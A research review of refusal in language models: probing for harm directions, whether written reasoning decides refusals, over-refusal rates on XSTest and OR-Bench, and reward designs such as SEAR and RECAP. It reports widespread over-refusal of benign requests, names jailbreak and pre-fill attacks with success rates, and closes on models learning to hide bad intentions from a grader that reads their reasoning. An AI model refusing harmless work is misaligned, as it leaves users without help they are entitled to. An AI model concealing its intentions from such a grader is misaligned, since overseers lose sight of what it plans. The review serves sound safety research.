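The refused harmless instructions are also some evidence that vocabulary alone doesn't explain the clusters. These instructions often contain alarming words, which should have placed them near the harmful cluster if vocabulary were the whole explanation, but at the end of the instruction they were closer to the harmless one. This evidence depends on which requests the team used, and a set of rewrites like Wang and colleagues' would be a stricter test.

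The choice of layer or token position might explain part of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal at one particular token, while Wang and colleagues mostly used the last layer. But probes on the first and middle layers generalised just as badly as those on the last.

The real conflict is over what a score means. Zhao and colleagues treat a prompt's position between the clusters as the model's "belief" about harm. Wang and colleagues' results show that such a score can be badly wrong on prompts that differ from the training set, so a high score on an unfamiliar prompt doesn't establish that the model represents it as harmful. (The same caution applies to the separation margins of TARS.)

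### Does the harm signal come from pretraining?

The clearest evidence comes from Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developer has released versions from many stages of training. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, 2026) computed harm directions in 39 of these versions, from the untrained network to the finished chat model. It measured how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, where guessing would give 50%.

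On ordinary test prompts, the directions worked almost perfectly even in the untrained network, which can't represent meaning, so they must have relied on the words alone. When Pace and colleagues used Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites as the comparison instead, the untrained network did no better than chance, and scores tended to rise during training. This suggests that a model gradually acquires information about harm beyond the form of a request.

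Olmo's internal representation of harm comes at least partly from pretraining. Pace and colleagues found that harm directions from late in pretraining could make the finished chat model refuse more, though only modestly. Directions from after supervised fine-tuning were much more effective, and the harm directions changed most during fine-tuning. They then stayed much the same through preference training and in the finished model. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* found that the model's safety-related values increased during supervised fine-tuning. They decreased during preference training, mostly because the model became less inclined to refuse. Together, the two studies suggest that preference training changed how readily Olmo refused but not how it represented harm.

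Studies of other models also find that safety training builds on representations formed in pretraining, but they differ on how much it changes them. Arditi and colleagues took refusal directions from chat models and tested them in the corresponding base models, which have had only pretraining. Harmful prompts activated these directions in the base models too, and harmless ones did not. Arditi and colleagues conclude that safety training repurposes an existing direction.

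Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, computed a separate refusal direction in each model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's direction had little in common with those of the trained models. The finished chat model refused only 8% of harmless prompts when they added the base model's direction, compared with 98% when they added the direction from a version whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. By contrast, a direction for whether a statement is true stayed nearly the same throughout training.

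These results are compatible if a base model distinguishes harmful prompts along several directions and safety training attaches refusal to one of them. That direction would already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base model, but a difference in means computed there would pick out a different one. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that probes for safety refusals work better on refusals due to missing knowledge than the reverse, and that base models show this pattern before fine-tuning.

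### The same pretraining can lead to different behaviour

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the same base models in three ways on nearly the same data. The first method was supervised fine-tuning on answers, the second added reasoning that justified each safety decision, and the third, ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows how often each model refused safe XSTest questions.

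| Base model | Before training | Supervised | Supervised, with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

All the models in a row start from the same pretrained model, so what that model learned about harm in pretraining can't explain the differences within a row. The training method also changed the refusal directions, which moved away from the base model's and from one another. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to those from training with reasoning.

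Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the activations in one layer at a time with those from a different prompt, to see where refusal comes from. In almost every trained model, replacing even the first layer's activations affected refusal, which they take as a sign that harm concepts come from pretraining. But first-layer activations still closely reflect the words in the prompt. Wang and colleagues' probes at that layer were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar datasets and failed on others, so the effect on refusal may reflect vocabulary.

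The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning on a model's own answers, because those answers and the changing rewards would have made the methods harder to compare. So it can't show how an outcome-only safety reward affects the refusal or harmfulness direction.

### What undisclosed training data leaves open

Most of the models in these studies are finished versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, whose developers publish the weights but not the full training data. A finished model has usually been through several kinds of training, so a difference between it and its base model can't be attributed to any one of them. Without the data, we also can't tell whether a model that separates harmful from harmless requests learned to do so from a reward, from example refusals or from borderline prompts, or whether it was trained on the test questions.

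Base models aren't a clean baseline either. In Du and colleagues' tests, the Llama base model already refused 21% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. It could have learned this from chatbot conversations in its pretraining data, but outsiders can't check.

Olmo is the main exception. Its developer, Ai2, publishes the preference data, training recipes, and intermediate versions. Researchers could train one copy of the Olmo base model with a safety-only reward and another with a reward that also counts helpfulness, then compare the two copies' harm directions on prompts that differ in harm but not in form.

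## Does a model's written reasoning decide whether it refuses?

The harm signal that Zhao and colleagues found appears at the end of the user's instruction, before the model has written anything. A reasoning model then writes a chain of thought, which may discuss the request's innocent and harmful readings. This reasoning could help determine whether the model refuses, or it could only justify a decision the model has already made. Researchers test this by keeping the request fixed and varying the reasoning. The reasoning helps determine the response if changing one changes the other, but it is mostly justification if almost any reasoning leads to the same response.

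In the open models tested so far, whether a model refuses is usually predictable before its reasoning starts, and most of the weighing it writes out doesn't change the outcome. But on some borderline requests, the same model refuses or answers depending on which chain of thought it happens to write.

### Predicting the outcome from the first token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreak attempts, and 2,885 benign prompts from tests designed to provoke over-refusal, such as OR-Bench's hard subset. Four classifiers judged whether each final answer was a refusal.

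The team enlarged the benign set to 6,750 prompts and trained a probe on the model's last-layer activations at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether it would refuse. They measured the probe by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt the model refused gets a higher score than one it answered. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95 across the four models, and 0.90 to 0.97 when the team pooled harmful and benign prompts.

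As a control, they trained a second probe on the text of the first token alone. On the pooled prompts, it was at or near chance for three of the models and reached only 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B, so the first token is a poor predictor of the outcome. However, the first probe could still be relying on the wording of the prompt, which the activations also reflect. A stricter control would predict refusals from the words of the prompt, much as Wang and colleagues did with their word-counting classifier.

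The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end. This suggests that the model begins to lean towards refusing or answering once it has read the whole request, before it starts reasoning.

However, a probe could succeed even if the written reasoning determines the outcome, because certain prompts reliably lead to reasoning that ends in a refusal. Similarly, we can predict that a chess program will beat a beginner before either has moved, even though the program still needs its moves to win.

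### How soon the outcome settles

Ri and colleagues therefore also varied the reasoning. They sampled eight chains of thought per prompt, cut each one off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut-off point. If a share $q$ of those eight answers are refusals, the continuation variance at that point is

$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 0 when all eight answers are refusals or none are, 0.75 when six are refusals, and 1 when the answers split evenly. If each answer were a coin flip, the average would be 0.875. The observed average in every model was below 0.2 when the first 20% of the reasoning was kept, and it fell further as more was kept. So the outcome rarely changes once a model has written the first fifth of its reasoning.

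A low average can hide a minority of undecided cases. If eight out of ten cut-off points are completely settled and the other two are evenly split, the average is only 0.2. Those two could easily come from the gray-area requests.

The measure also can't show whether the outcome was settled before the reasoning began. Suppose four of a prompt's eight chains of thought always lead to a refusal and the other four always lead to an answer. The continuation variance is then zero for all eight, even though whether the model refuses depends entirely on which chain of thought it writes. The model may decide in the first fifth of the chain of thought, which is already part of its reasoning.

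### Turning the reasoning off

A more direct test is to compare a model's responses with and without reasoning. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt in each mode and labelled the prompt by what most of the responses did. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same label in both modes, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or benign.

Reasoning changed the usual outcome on up to 30% of prompts, but it didn't make the models better at judging which requests to refuse. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4 tended to comply more with both harmful and benign requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. This is what we would expect if reasoning mainly moves a model's threshold for refusing. Results were similar under more lenient measures that also counted small shifts in the right direction, though Phi-4 was a mild exception.

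*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports an even smaller effect on overall rates. Turning reasoning on changed the refusal rates of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 by at most 1.5 percentage points, though changes in opposite directions on different prompts could cancel out in these totals. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning affected how the model explained its refusals more than how often it refused. The share of refusals that gave no explanation fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, and the share that gave ethical reasons rose from 75.4% to 82.9%.

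Prompting a model to reason doesn't seem to help much either. When Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to their fine-tuned models' prompts, false refusals changed only slightly and in no consistent direction.

### Changes of mind that change nothing

Ri and colleagues tested whether shifts in a model's chain of thought affect its response. These shifts can look like real deliberation. For example, the model might write that a request sounds dangerous, then that the user is probably writing a novel, then that declining would be safer.

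Researchers sampled four chains of thought for each of 500 prompts and had three language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Only 15% to 34% of the chains of thought ever switched between refusal and compliance. For each switch, the researchers cut the reasoning off just before and just after it and sampled 100 final responses from each point.

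If 97 of 100 responses are refusals before an apparent change of mind and 96 are refusals after it, the change has made no difference. The team called an outcome locked when at least 95% of the responses before the change already agreed. About 74% of the changes came when the outcome was locked. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of all changes had no statistically significant effect.

Of the chains of thought that affected the response, 87% to 98% moved it in the direction the text implied. So written reasoning can steer these models, but it does so rarely, in at most about one in five chains of thought on average.

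*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) found a similar gap between text and outcome in two smaller models fine-tuned to reason. About 40% of responses with extended reasoning were harmful, and 67% of those harmful responses mentioned safety or ethics in their reasoning. The paper calls this "a decision failure, not a perception failure". The mentions alone are weak evidence of perception, because a model can learn to write about ethics without assessing the request, but the paper also cites probe results. Kim and Kumar similarly describe reasoning that stays safe throughout as a "rubber-stamp".

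### Requests that could go either way

The best evidence that reasoning does decide some cases comes from Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. They compared how much a model's responses vary when only the prompt is fixed with how much they vary when the chain of thought is fixed too. Continuation variance leaves out this comparison.

The experiment used 2,446 prompts, about 1,000 of them borderline prompts from OR-Bench. For each prompt, the researchers sampled five chains of thought, then five responses from each chain. A grader scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If half the responses to a prompt score 0 and half score 1, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.5.

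| Model | Standard deviation, prompt fixed | Standard deviation, prompt and reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning fixed roughly halved the variation in the two DeepSeek models and nearly eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B. The prompt and each model's parameters stayed the same throughout, so differences in the reasoning text must have caused the variation that disappeared. The first column also supports Ri and colleagues, because GPT-OSS-20B's responses varied little even before its reasoning was fixed. On most prompts, it responded the same way whatever reasoning it wrote.

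The exceptions include gray-area requests. One prompt asked GPT-OSS-20B which phrases or actions might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm. Someone might ask this either to avoid causing distress or to cause it. Two of the five chains of thought led to a full answer every time, and the other three led to a refusal every time. The results split in the same way for a request for a post arguing that surrogacy should be banned. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose these prompts because the outcome depended on the reasoning, so the examples show that this happens but not how often.

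Even when a model's reasoning determines whether it refuses, the model may not be weighing harm. When the team asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B how to commit identity theft, the first sentence of its reasoning often determined whether it complied. The model almost always complied when that sentence described it as trying to figure out how someone might do this, but it refused in all 15 runs when the sentence described someone asking it how to do this. The request and the harm were the same in both cases, and only the model's phrasing differed.

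This is like a topic heuristic, except that it responds to the wording of the reasoning instead of the request. The same openings had similar effects on the other DeepSeek model, which had also learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function, whereas GPT-OSS-20B was also trained with reinforcement learning. But the models also differ in size and in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

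In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed even less of the reasoning, making two distilled DeepSeek models begin with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety". Harmful responses on the StrongREJECT test fell from 37% to 4% in one model and from 49% to 20% in the other. They then trained a special token to have the same effect. The token made both models much safer against plain harmful requests, but refusals on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 11.6% in one and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the other. The start of the reasoning clearly affects whether a model refuses, but one word can't contain an argument about what an answer would enable.

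A model's decision to refuse isn't always fixed at the start of its reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in reasoning models that do badly on safety tests, an internal refusal signal stayed high during the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the end. Safer models showed little or no drop. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that in one distilled DeepSeek model, refusal depended jointly on the model's activations and its written reasoning.

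### Could an early decision be a good one?

Ri and colleagues agree that an early decision isn't a failure in itself. Some requests, such as one for a pancake recipe, are easy to recognize as harmless without long reasoning. An early decision could also rest on a good internal representation of harm, like the harmfulness direction.

These four models' behaviour doesn't fit that hopeful reading very well. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts, and GPT-OSS-20B refused 44.9% of the benign ones. Many of the models' decisions were wrong, and reasoning did not reliably correct them. The models may have represented the harm without acting on it, but the probe can't show this because it predicts refusal, not harm.

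The errors were also concentrated on borderline requests. The four models refused 1% to 11% of the safe questions on XSTest, but 6% to 58% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. A quick decision is usually good enough on XSTest but often isn't on the hard subset, so deliberation could be most useful there.

Nearly all of Ri and colleagues' benign prompts were borderline in this way, and the team reported some results for them separately. On these prompts too, most changes of mind had no effect, and reasoning still did not improve the models' decisions across harmful and benign prompts combined. But a prompt can look borderline to a person and still get the same response from a model every time. The study didn't separately analyse the prompts on which each model was undecided, which is where Yamaguchi and colleagues found that reasoning matters most.

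### Do safety methods make the reasoning matter more?

Ri and colleagues also tested nine existing safety methods on the four models. Three add text to the reasoning as the model writes it. SafePath, for instance, starts the reasoning with "Let's think about safety first." The other six train the model further. STAR-1 has the model imitate 1,000 examples of safety reasoning, while RAPO combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts the model complied with, followed by the percentage of benign prompts it refused.

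| Model | No added method | SafePath | STAR-1 | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 34.7 / 35.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 30.7 / 49.1 | 39.2 / 49.8 | 17.7 / 49.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 55.4 / 53.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 | 71.7 / 14.8 | 44.0 / 67.5 |

Over-refusal rose in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and method, and none improved both figures. Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

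This may be slightly too harsh. RAPO widened the gap between Qwen3-8B's refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts from 7 percentage points to 30, and Olmo's from 8 to 32. Some widening is normal when a model that answers nearly everything starts refusing a moderate share of prompts, but these models may also have become better at distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones. But after RAPO, Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B refused benign prompts more often than harmful ones. The team had to adapt the method to those models' formats, which might have contributed.

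The methods didn't make the reasoning more influential. Those that add text mostly reduced how often a model switched between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance, including the switches that affected the response. Training on a model's own reasoning had the same effect. Training on reasoning from other sources made the outcome harder to predict from the first token, but didn't consistently increase the number of switches that affected the response. Because over-refusal also increased, the drop in switching suggests that the models were settling on refusal more firmly. Less switching alone wouldn't be a problem, since a model that reasons well may not need to switch.

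These results don't show what an outcome-only safety reward would do. The four models had different kinds of training before the experiment, and RAPO's reward isn't based on safety alone. There is also no obvious reason why such a reward would make reasoning matter more, since it reinforces any text that comes before a safe answer. (The Qwen team's guard-only runs, where models refused about equally often with and without reasoning, are at least consistent with this.)

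### Two studies more favourable to reasoning

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) argue in *Beyond SFT* that reinforcement learning makes models safer by changing how they reflect. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a reward model that scores the reasoning and the answer together. On AIR-Bench, a test that counts refusals of risky requests, the model's score rose from 0.26 to 0.66, compared with 0.59 after supervised training on the same prompts. Its math results also improved slightly.

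To examine the reasoning, they looked at words that often mark a second thought, such as "wait", "hmm" and "but". At each one, they measured the entropy of the model's prediction, which is a measure of its uncertainty in bits:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of each possible next token. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit. On unsafe prompts, the average was 0.24 bits before training, 0.12 after supervised training and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. For a choice between two tokens, 0.24 bits corresponds to odds of about 96 to 4, and 0.09 to about 99 to 1. On mathematics problems, the average stayed close to its original value after reinforcement learning (3.00 bits, down from 3.12).

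Jia and colleagues interpret the drop as reinforcement learning suppressing unsafe exploration while leaving useful exploration alone. But the measurement doesn't show that the reasoning caused the safer answers. The team gave every model text written by the original model and recorded only how certain each was about the next token. They never changed the reasoning to see whether the answer would change. A model that would have refused regardless of its reasoning might also be more certain at these points. The study also didn't test over-refusal, so the higher scores could partly come from models refusing more requests of all kinds.

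Another of the team's results supports the sceptics. Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B was less safe with reasoning than without it. On prompts about deception, for example, its safety score was 0.71 with reasoning and 0.90 without.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studies models trained to imitate the safety reasoning of stronger ones, using seven teachers and six students. "Deep" here means that the training is hard to bypass. The PAIR attack, which rewrites requests, succeeded against an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B chat model 68% of the time, but only 18% after this training. For a much smaller Llama model, the rate fell only from 88% to 68%.

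The trained models were also inconsistent. When the team sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe response in a single try got safe responses more than half the time. For these prompts, the request alone doesn't determine whether the response is safe, which agrees with Yamaguchi and colleagues' findings. But Pathmanathan and Huang didn't hold the reasoning fixed, so the difference between safe and unsafe responses could arise in the reasoning or in the final answer. The unsafe responses usually contained reasoning too.

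They traced the unsafe responses to the student's earlier training. At the last token of an unsafe response, the student's activations were more similar to those of the same model before it learned safety reasoning. Choosing the least similar of the eight responses cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three tests. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the reductions were 22% to 48%. Because the comparison uses a finished response, it can help identify an unsafe answer but can't show when or why the model decided to give it. The team also didn't test harmless requests that look risky, so the selection may partly work by favouring refusals.

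## Would rewarding the reasoning help?

Most of what these models write before answering doesn't change whether they refuse, so one remedy would be to train the reasoning itself with a process reward, which gives the reasoning its own score. In June 2026, Kim and Kumar tried this with SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning), which improved the balance between safety and over-refusal by a few points in one small model. The main objection is that when coding agents' reasoning affected their reward, it became a much worse guide to what they were doing.

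### Two safe answers, two kinds of reasoning

In mathematics, a model can pursue a wrong idea, notice the mistake and recover. Kim and Kumar looked for similar recoveries in safety. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models and scored the reasoning and the answers separately with OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text. Most of the reasoning stayed safe, but when it became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar conclude that models either avoid the harmful reading of a request or follow it to a harmful answer, and that both behaviors contribute to over-refusal.

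The experiment is weak support for a claim about over-refusal because, as the paper acknowledges, the prompts weren't ambiguous. A plainly harmful prompt has no innocent reading, so a model that refuses it without first planning the crime has done nothing wrong. A low harmfulness score also doesn't mean that the model ignored the danger, because a model can reason about harm without writing anything harmful, as in "A stalker could use this to find someone."

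Their argument about rewards doesn't depend on this experiment. If two responses end in similar refusals, a single score for the whole response can't favour the one with better reasoning. SEAR therefore uses two scores on harmful prompts. If $M$ stands for the classifier's scores in its various categories, the rewards for the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$ are

$$r_h(z) = \min\big(\max M(z),\, 0.3\big) \qquad\qquad r_s(y) = 1 - \max M(y)$$

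The first rewards harmful reasoning, up to a cap of 0.3, and the second rewards a safe answer. This is the opposite of the Qwen team's guard-only reward, under which a model in thinking mode lost the whole reward if its reasoning was unsafe.

Suppose a model writes four responses to a harmful prompt. One explores how somebody might carry out the request and then declines. Two refuse without exploring anything. The last explores and then gives a harmful answer with a safety score of 0.2. If exploring earns 0.3 and not exploring earns 0, the advantages are:

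| Response | Answer-only reward | Combined reward | Separate rewards: reasoning | Separate rewards: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explores, then declines | +0.58 | +1.22 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Refuses at once (two responses) | +0.58 | +0.17 | −1.00 | +0.58 |
| Explores, then gives a harmful answer | −1.73 | −1.57 | +1.00 | −1.73 |

The answer-only reward gives every refusal the same score. The combined reward adds the reasoning and answer scores and applies the total to the whole response, so it favours exploring before declining but also penalises similar exploring when the answer is harmful. Separate rewards penalise only the harmful answer.

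### Why a single combined score failed

Kim and Kumar began with the model from the first, supervised stage of TARS and trained it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. About a tenth of the harmless prompts were borderline ones from OR-Bench. They rewarded the model for helpfulness on the harmless prompts.

The first experiment used the combined reward. The answers soon became about as safe as they could get, but the reasoning on harmful prompts kept getting more harmful. This spread to the reasoning on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. This may be because of how GRPO calculates advantages. When every answer in a group is equally safe, the rewards differ only in their reasoning scores, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. The cap removes any extra reward for harmfulness above 0.3 but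 doesn't penalise it.

The second attempt excluded from each update any response whose answer already had the maximum safety score. The reasoning then became less harmful, even though the reward still favoured harmful reasoning. In the example above, this filter would remove all three refusals and leave only the response that explored and then went wrong. Everything in that response would get an advantage of −1.57, so the model would learn to avoid exploring.

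Separate rewards solved both problems. The reasoning became more harmful and then levelled off, while the answers stayed safe. The final recipe still filters out responses whose answers have an advantage of zero, so once all the answers in a group are equally safe, the reasoning in that group gets no training signal.

### How much SEAR gained

Kim and Kumar measured $d$, how often each model resisted PAIR and GCG attacks, and $c$, how often it answered harmless but risky-sounding questions. They combined the two as a quadratic mean, $\sqrt{(d^2+c^2)/2}$. They also ran a pre-fill attack, which replaces the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text from another model and lets the attacked model continue from there. The last two columns show the average safety of the answers under this attack on two sets of harmful prompts, ClearHarm and Fortress.

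| Reward | Safety and compliance combined | Pre-fill, ClearHarm | Pre-fill, Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAR (separate) | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| Combined | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Answer only | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |

The answer-only run also rewarded helpfulness on harmless prompts, so its answer-level reward was not an outcome-only safety reward. SEAR scored 0.038 higher, which would be about four percentage points if safety and compliance rose equally. The combined reward produced nearly half of that gain despite its problems in training. Separating the rewards, the step the paper calls crucial, accounts for the remaining 0.020.

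The quadratic mean is a lenient way to combine the two measures. A model that refused everything would score 1 for safety and 0 for compliance, and its overall score would be 0.71, compared with 0 under a harmonic mean.

It is also somewhat unclear how repeatable the gap is. Competing rewards can make a model swing back and forth during training, so Kim and Kumar trained four models with each method and averaged the four models' weights into one model. The comparison is fair because they did this for all three methods, but each score describes a single averaged model, so the scores alone don't show how much chance affected them. Chance can matter a lot in this kind of training, as the repeat runs of MOSAIC showed.

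With only 1.5 billion parameters, SEAR outscored the 7-billion-parameter version of TARS (0.909). But a larger model may already explore more, or may respond differently to a reward for harmful reasoning.

It's also debatable whether SEAR learned the kind of reasoning that gray-area requests need. In one of the paper's examples, the model works through a blackmail scheme from the prompt in the first person, then considers the law and refuses. This is closer to rehearsing a crime than to considering who might send such a request and why. The reasoning score applies only to prompts labelled harmful, so it doesn't reward finding an innocent reading. Kim and Kumar accept that other kinds of exploration may reduce over-refusal more than following the most harmful path.

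### Training models to recover from bad reasoning

A model can learn to recover from harmful reasoning without being rewarded for producing it. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method that supplies the harmful reasoning to the model.

A first experiment showed that borrowed reasoning can easily mislead a model. An 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model gave safe answers to 58% of harmful prompts. This fell to 45% when it had to continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, and rose to 71% when it was given the opening of a safer model's reasoning.

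During RECAP training, half of the safety prompts come with reasoning already started in the wrong direction. Harmful prompts come with reasoning towards complying, and harmless ones with reasoning towards refusing. The model continues from there and is trained only on the text it wrote itself. The reward depends on the prompt and the final answer, so it's an ordinary answer-level reward.

RECAP therefore works by changing where the model's reasoning starts. Normally, a model can do well by following its first inclination. When its reasoning starts out wrong, continuing that reasoning loses the reward, so the same answer-level reward favours models that correct themselves. Borderline prompts help similarly, because they create cases where judging a request by its topic fails.

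The comparison below is with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the same prompts but without the planted reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Safe, plain harmful prompts | Safe, harmful reasoning planted | Safe, jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Helpful, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 90.4 |
| 8B, DAPO | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| 8B, RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 91.9 |
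| 14B, before | 68.7 | 49.2 | 34.4 | 96.0 |
| 14B, DAPO | 99.0 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 96.8 |
| 14B, RECAP | 99.0 | 98.1 | 91.7 | 96.8 |

On the smaller model, ordinary training made XSTest answers much less helpful, while RECAP avoided this and improved safety. The larger model had little over-refusal to remove. The improvement on jailbreaks is the most useful result because nobody planted any reasoning in that test.

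Because the planted reasoning was always wrong, a model could do well on these prompts by reversing it, complying when the reasoning leans towards refusal and refusing when it plans to comply. This can't explain the gains on ordinary prompts, which have no planted reasoning to reverse. But it may explain why mixing in prompts without planted reasoning matters. Safety was lower when Peng and colleagues planted reasoning in every harmful prompt than when they planted it in an intermediate share, such as half. When they planted good reasoning instead of bad, the model did worse than with none, probably because it could earn the reward by continuing what it was given.

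Peng and colleagues report that RECAP models also revise their reasoning more often. But in another test, they replaced the entire chain of thought with harmful reasoning and made the model answer immediately. The 8-billion-parameter RECAP model still answered safely 98% of the time, against 70% for DAPO. It had no chance to revise the reasoning, so its safety in this test can't have come from writing better reasoning. It may have learned to judge the request independently of the written reasoning, which would protect it well against tampering but make that reasoning less informative about the answer.

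### Looking up rules instead of reciting them

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, criticizes a different way of shaping reasoning. Developers often train models on examples whose reasoning cites safety rules. According to the abstract, this creates "a rigid association between rule memorization and refusal". The model learns to match a request to a rule, and its reasoning then only confirms the match.

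For example, a model trained this way was given the XSTest question about how to beat one's wife at checkers. It refused, reasoning that the question fell under the policy on harassment and discrimination and that wanting to beat her might demean her.

The paper's alternative keeps 107 safety rules in an external document and gives the model a tool for consulting them. On the checkers question, the model looked up the rules, concluded that they didn't apply, and gave some advice on strategy. Training starts with about 3,500 examples of using or not using the tool, followed by reinforcement learning with a reward for safety and compliance. Apart from penalties for invented rules and formatting errors, this reward ignores the reasoning. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, where STAR-1 is the rule-citing training set:

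| Training | Safe responses, average | Over-refusal, average | Over-refusal, OR-Bench (hard subset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 5.1% | 15.1% |
| STAR-1 | 91.2% | 18.9% | 54.5% |
| STAR-1 with extra harmless examples | 84.7% | 15.2% | 50.3% |
| Lookup tool, supervised stage only | 97.2% | 15.0% | 43.8% |
| Lookup tool, after reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 4.3% | 5.2% |

The tool alone didn't prevent over-refusal. The untrained model refused 71.7% of the hard subset when it had the tool. Supervised training cut this to 43.8%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 5.2%. The reward for answering sensitive prompts probably explains much of that last drop. Those prompts and the hard subset used for testing both came from OR-Bench, and Qwen3Guard was both the training grader and the final judge, so the figures may overstate the method's benefit.

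The paper also describes a version trained without the tool, which used the phrase "according to my safety guidelines" in its reasoning instead of looking anything up. The paper reports that this version did worse on general reasoning tasks but does not report more over-refusal, so it is limited evidence that reciting rules causes refusals.

One of the paper's side experiments is more relevant to rewarding the reasoning process. During reinforcement learning, models used a tool to consult the rules more and more often. The team then subtracted 0.1 from the reward, out of a full 1.5, whenever the model used the tool on a sensitive prompt. Within 50 training steps, the model stopped consulting the rules on those prompts. The penalty was meant to make the model selective about using the tool, but never using it was easier to learn.

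The paper's solution was to leave the reward alone and adjust how much each response counts. In a group of $|G|$ responses, where $N_i$ made the same choice about the tool as response $i$, the advantage of response $i$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\left(\frac{|G|}{N_i}\right)^{\tau}$$

with $\tau = 0.5$ and weights that average 1. If six of eight responses use the tool, each of those gets a weight of 0.85 and the other two get 1.46. The majority's total weight falls from three times the minority's to about 1.7 times. This held tool use about 10% below its level under plain GRPO. On Qwen3-4B it improved general reasoning but not over-refusal, which was 6.0% with the weights and 4.4% without them. (A similar weighting could in principle stop refusals from dominating a group merely because they are common.)

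### Why OpenAI hid the reasoning from its grader

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, trains models on the kind of rule-citing reasoning that the ICML paper criticises. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. In the supervised stage, the model trains on examples of reasoning written with access to the safety policy, but isn't shown the policy itself. A reward model that is given the policy filters these examples. Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment and has a very similar supervised stage.

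OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, with the same reward model as the grader. It gives the grader only the prompt and the final answer, so the reasoning is supervised directly through examples but not scored during reinforcement learning.

The reasoning is hidden from the grader because a grader that can see it may penalise a model for writing down a bad intention. The model can then avoid the penalty by dropping the intention or by no longer writing it down, and the grader can't distinguish between the two.

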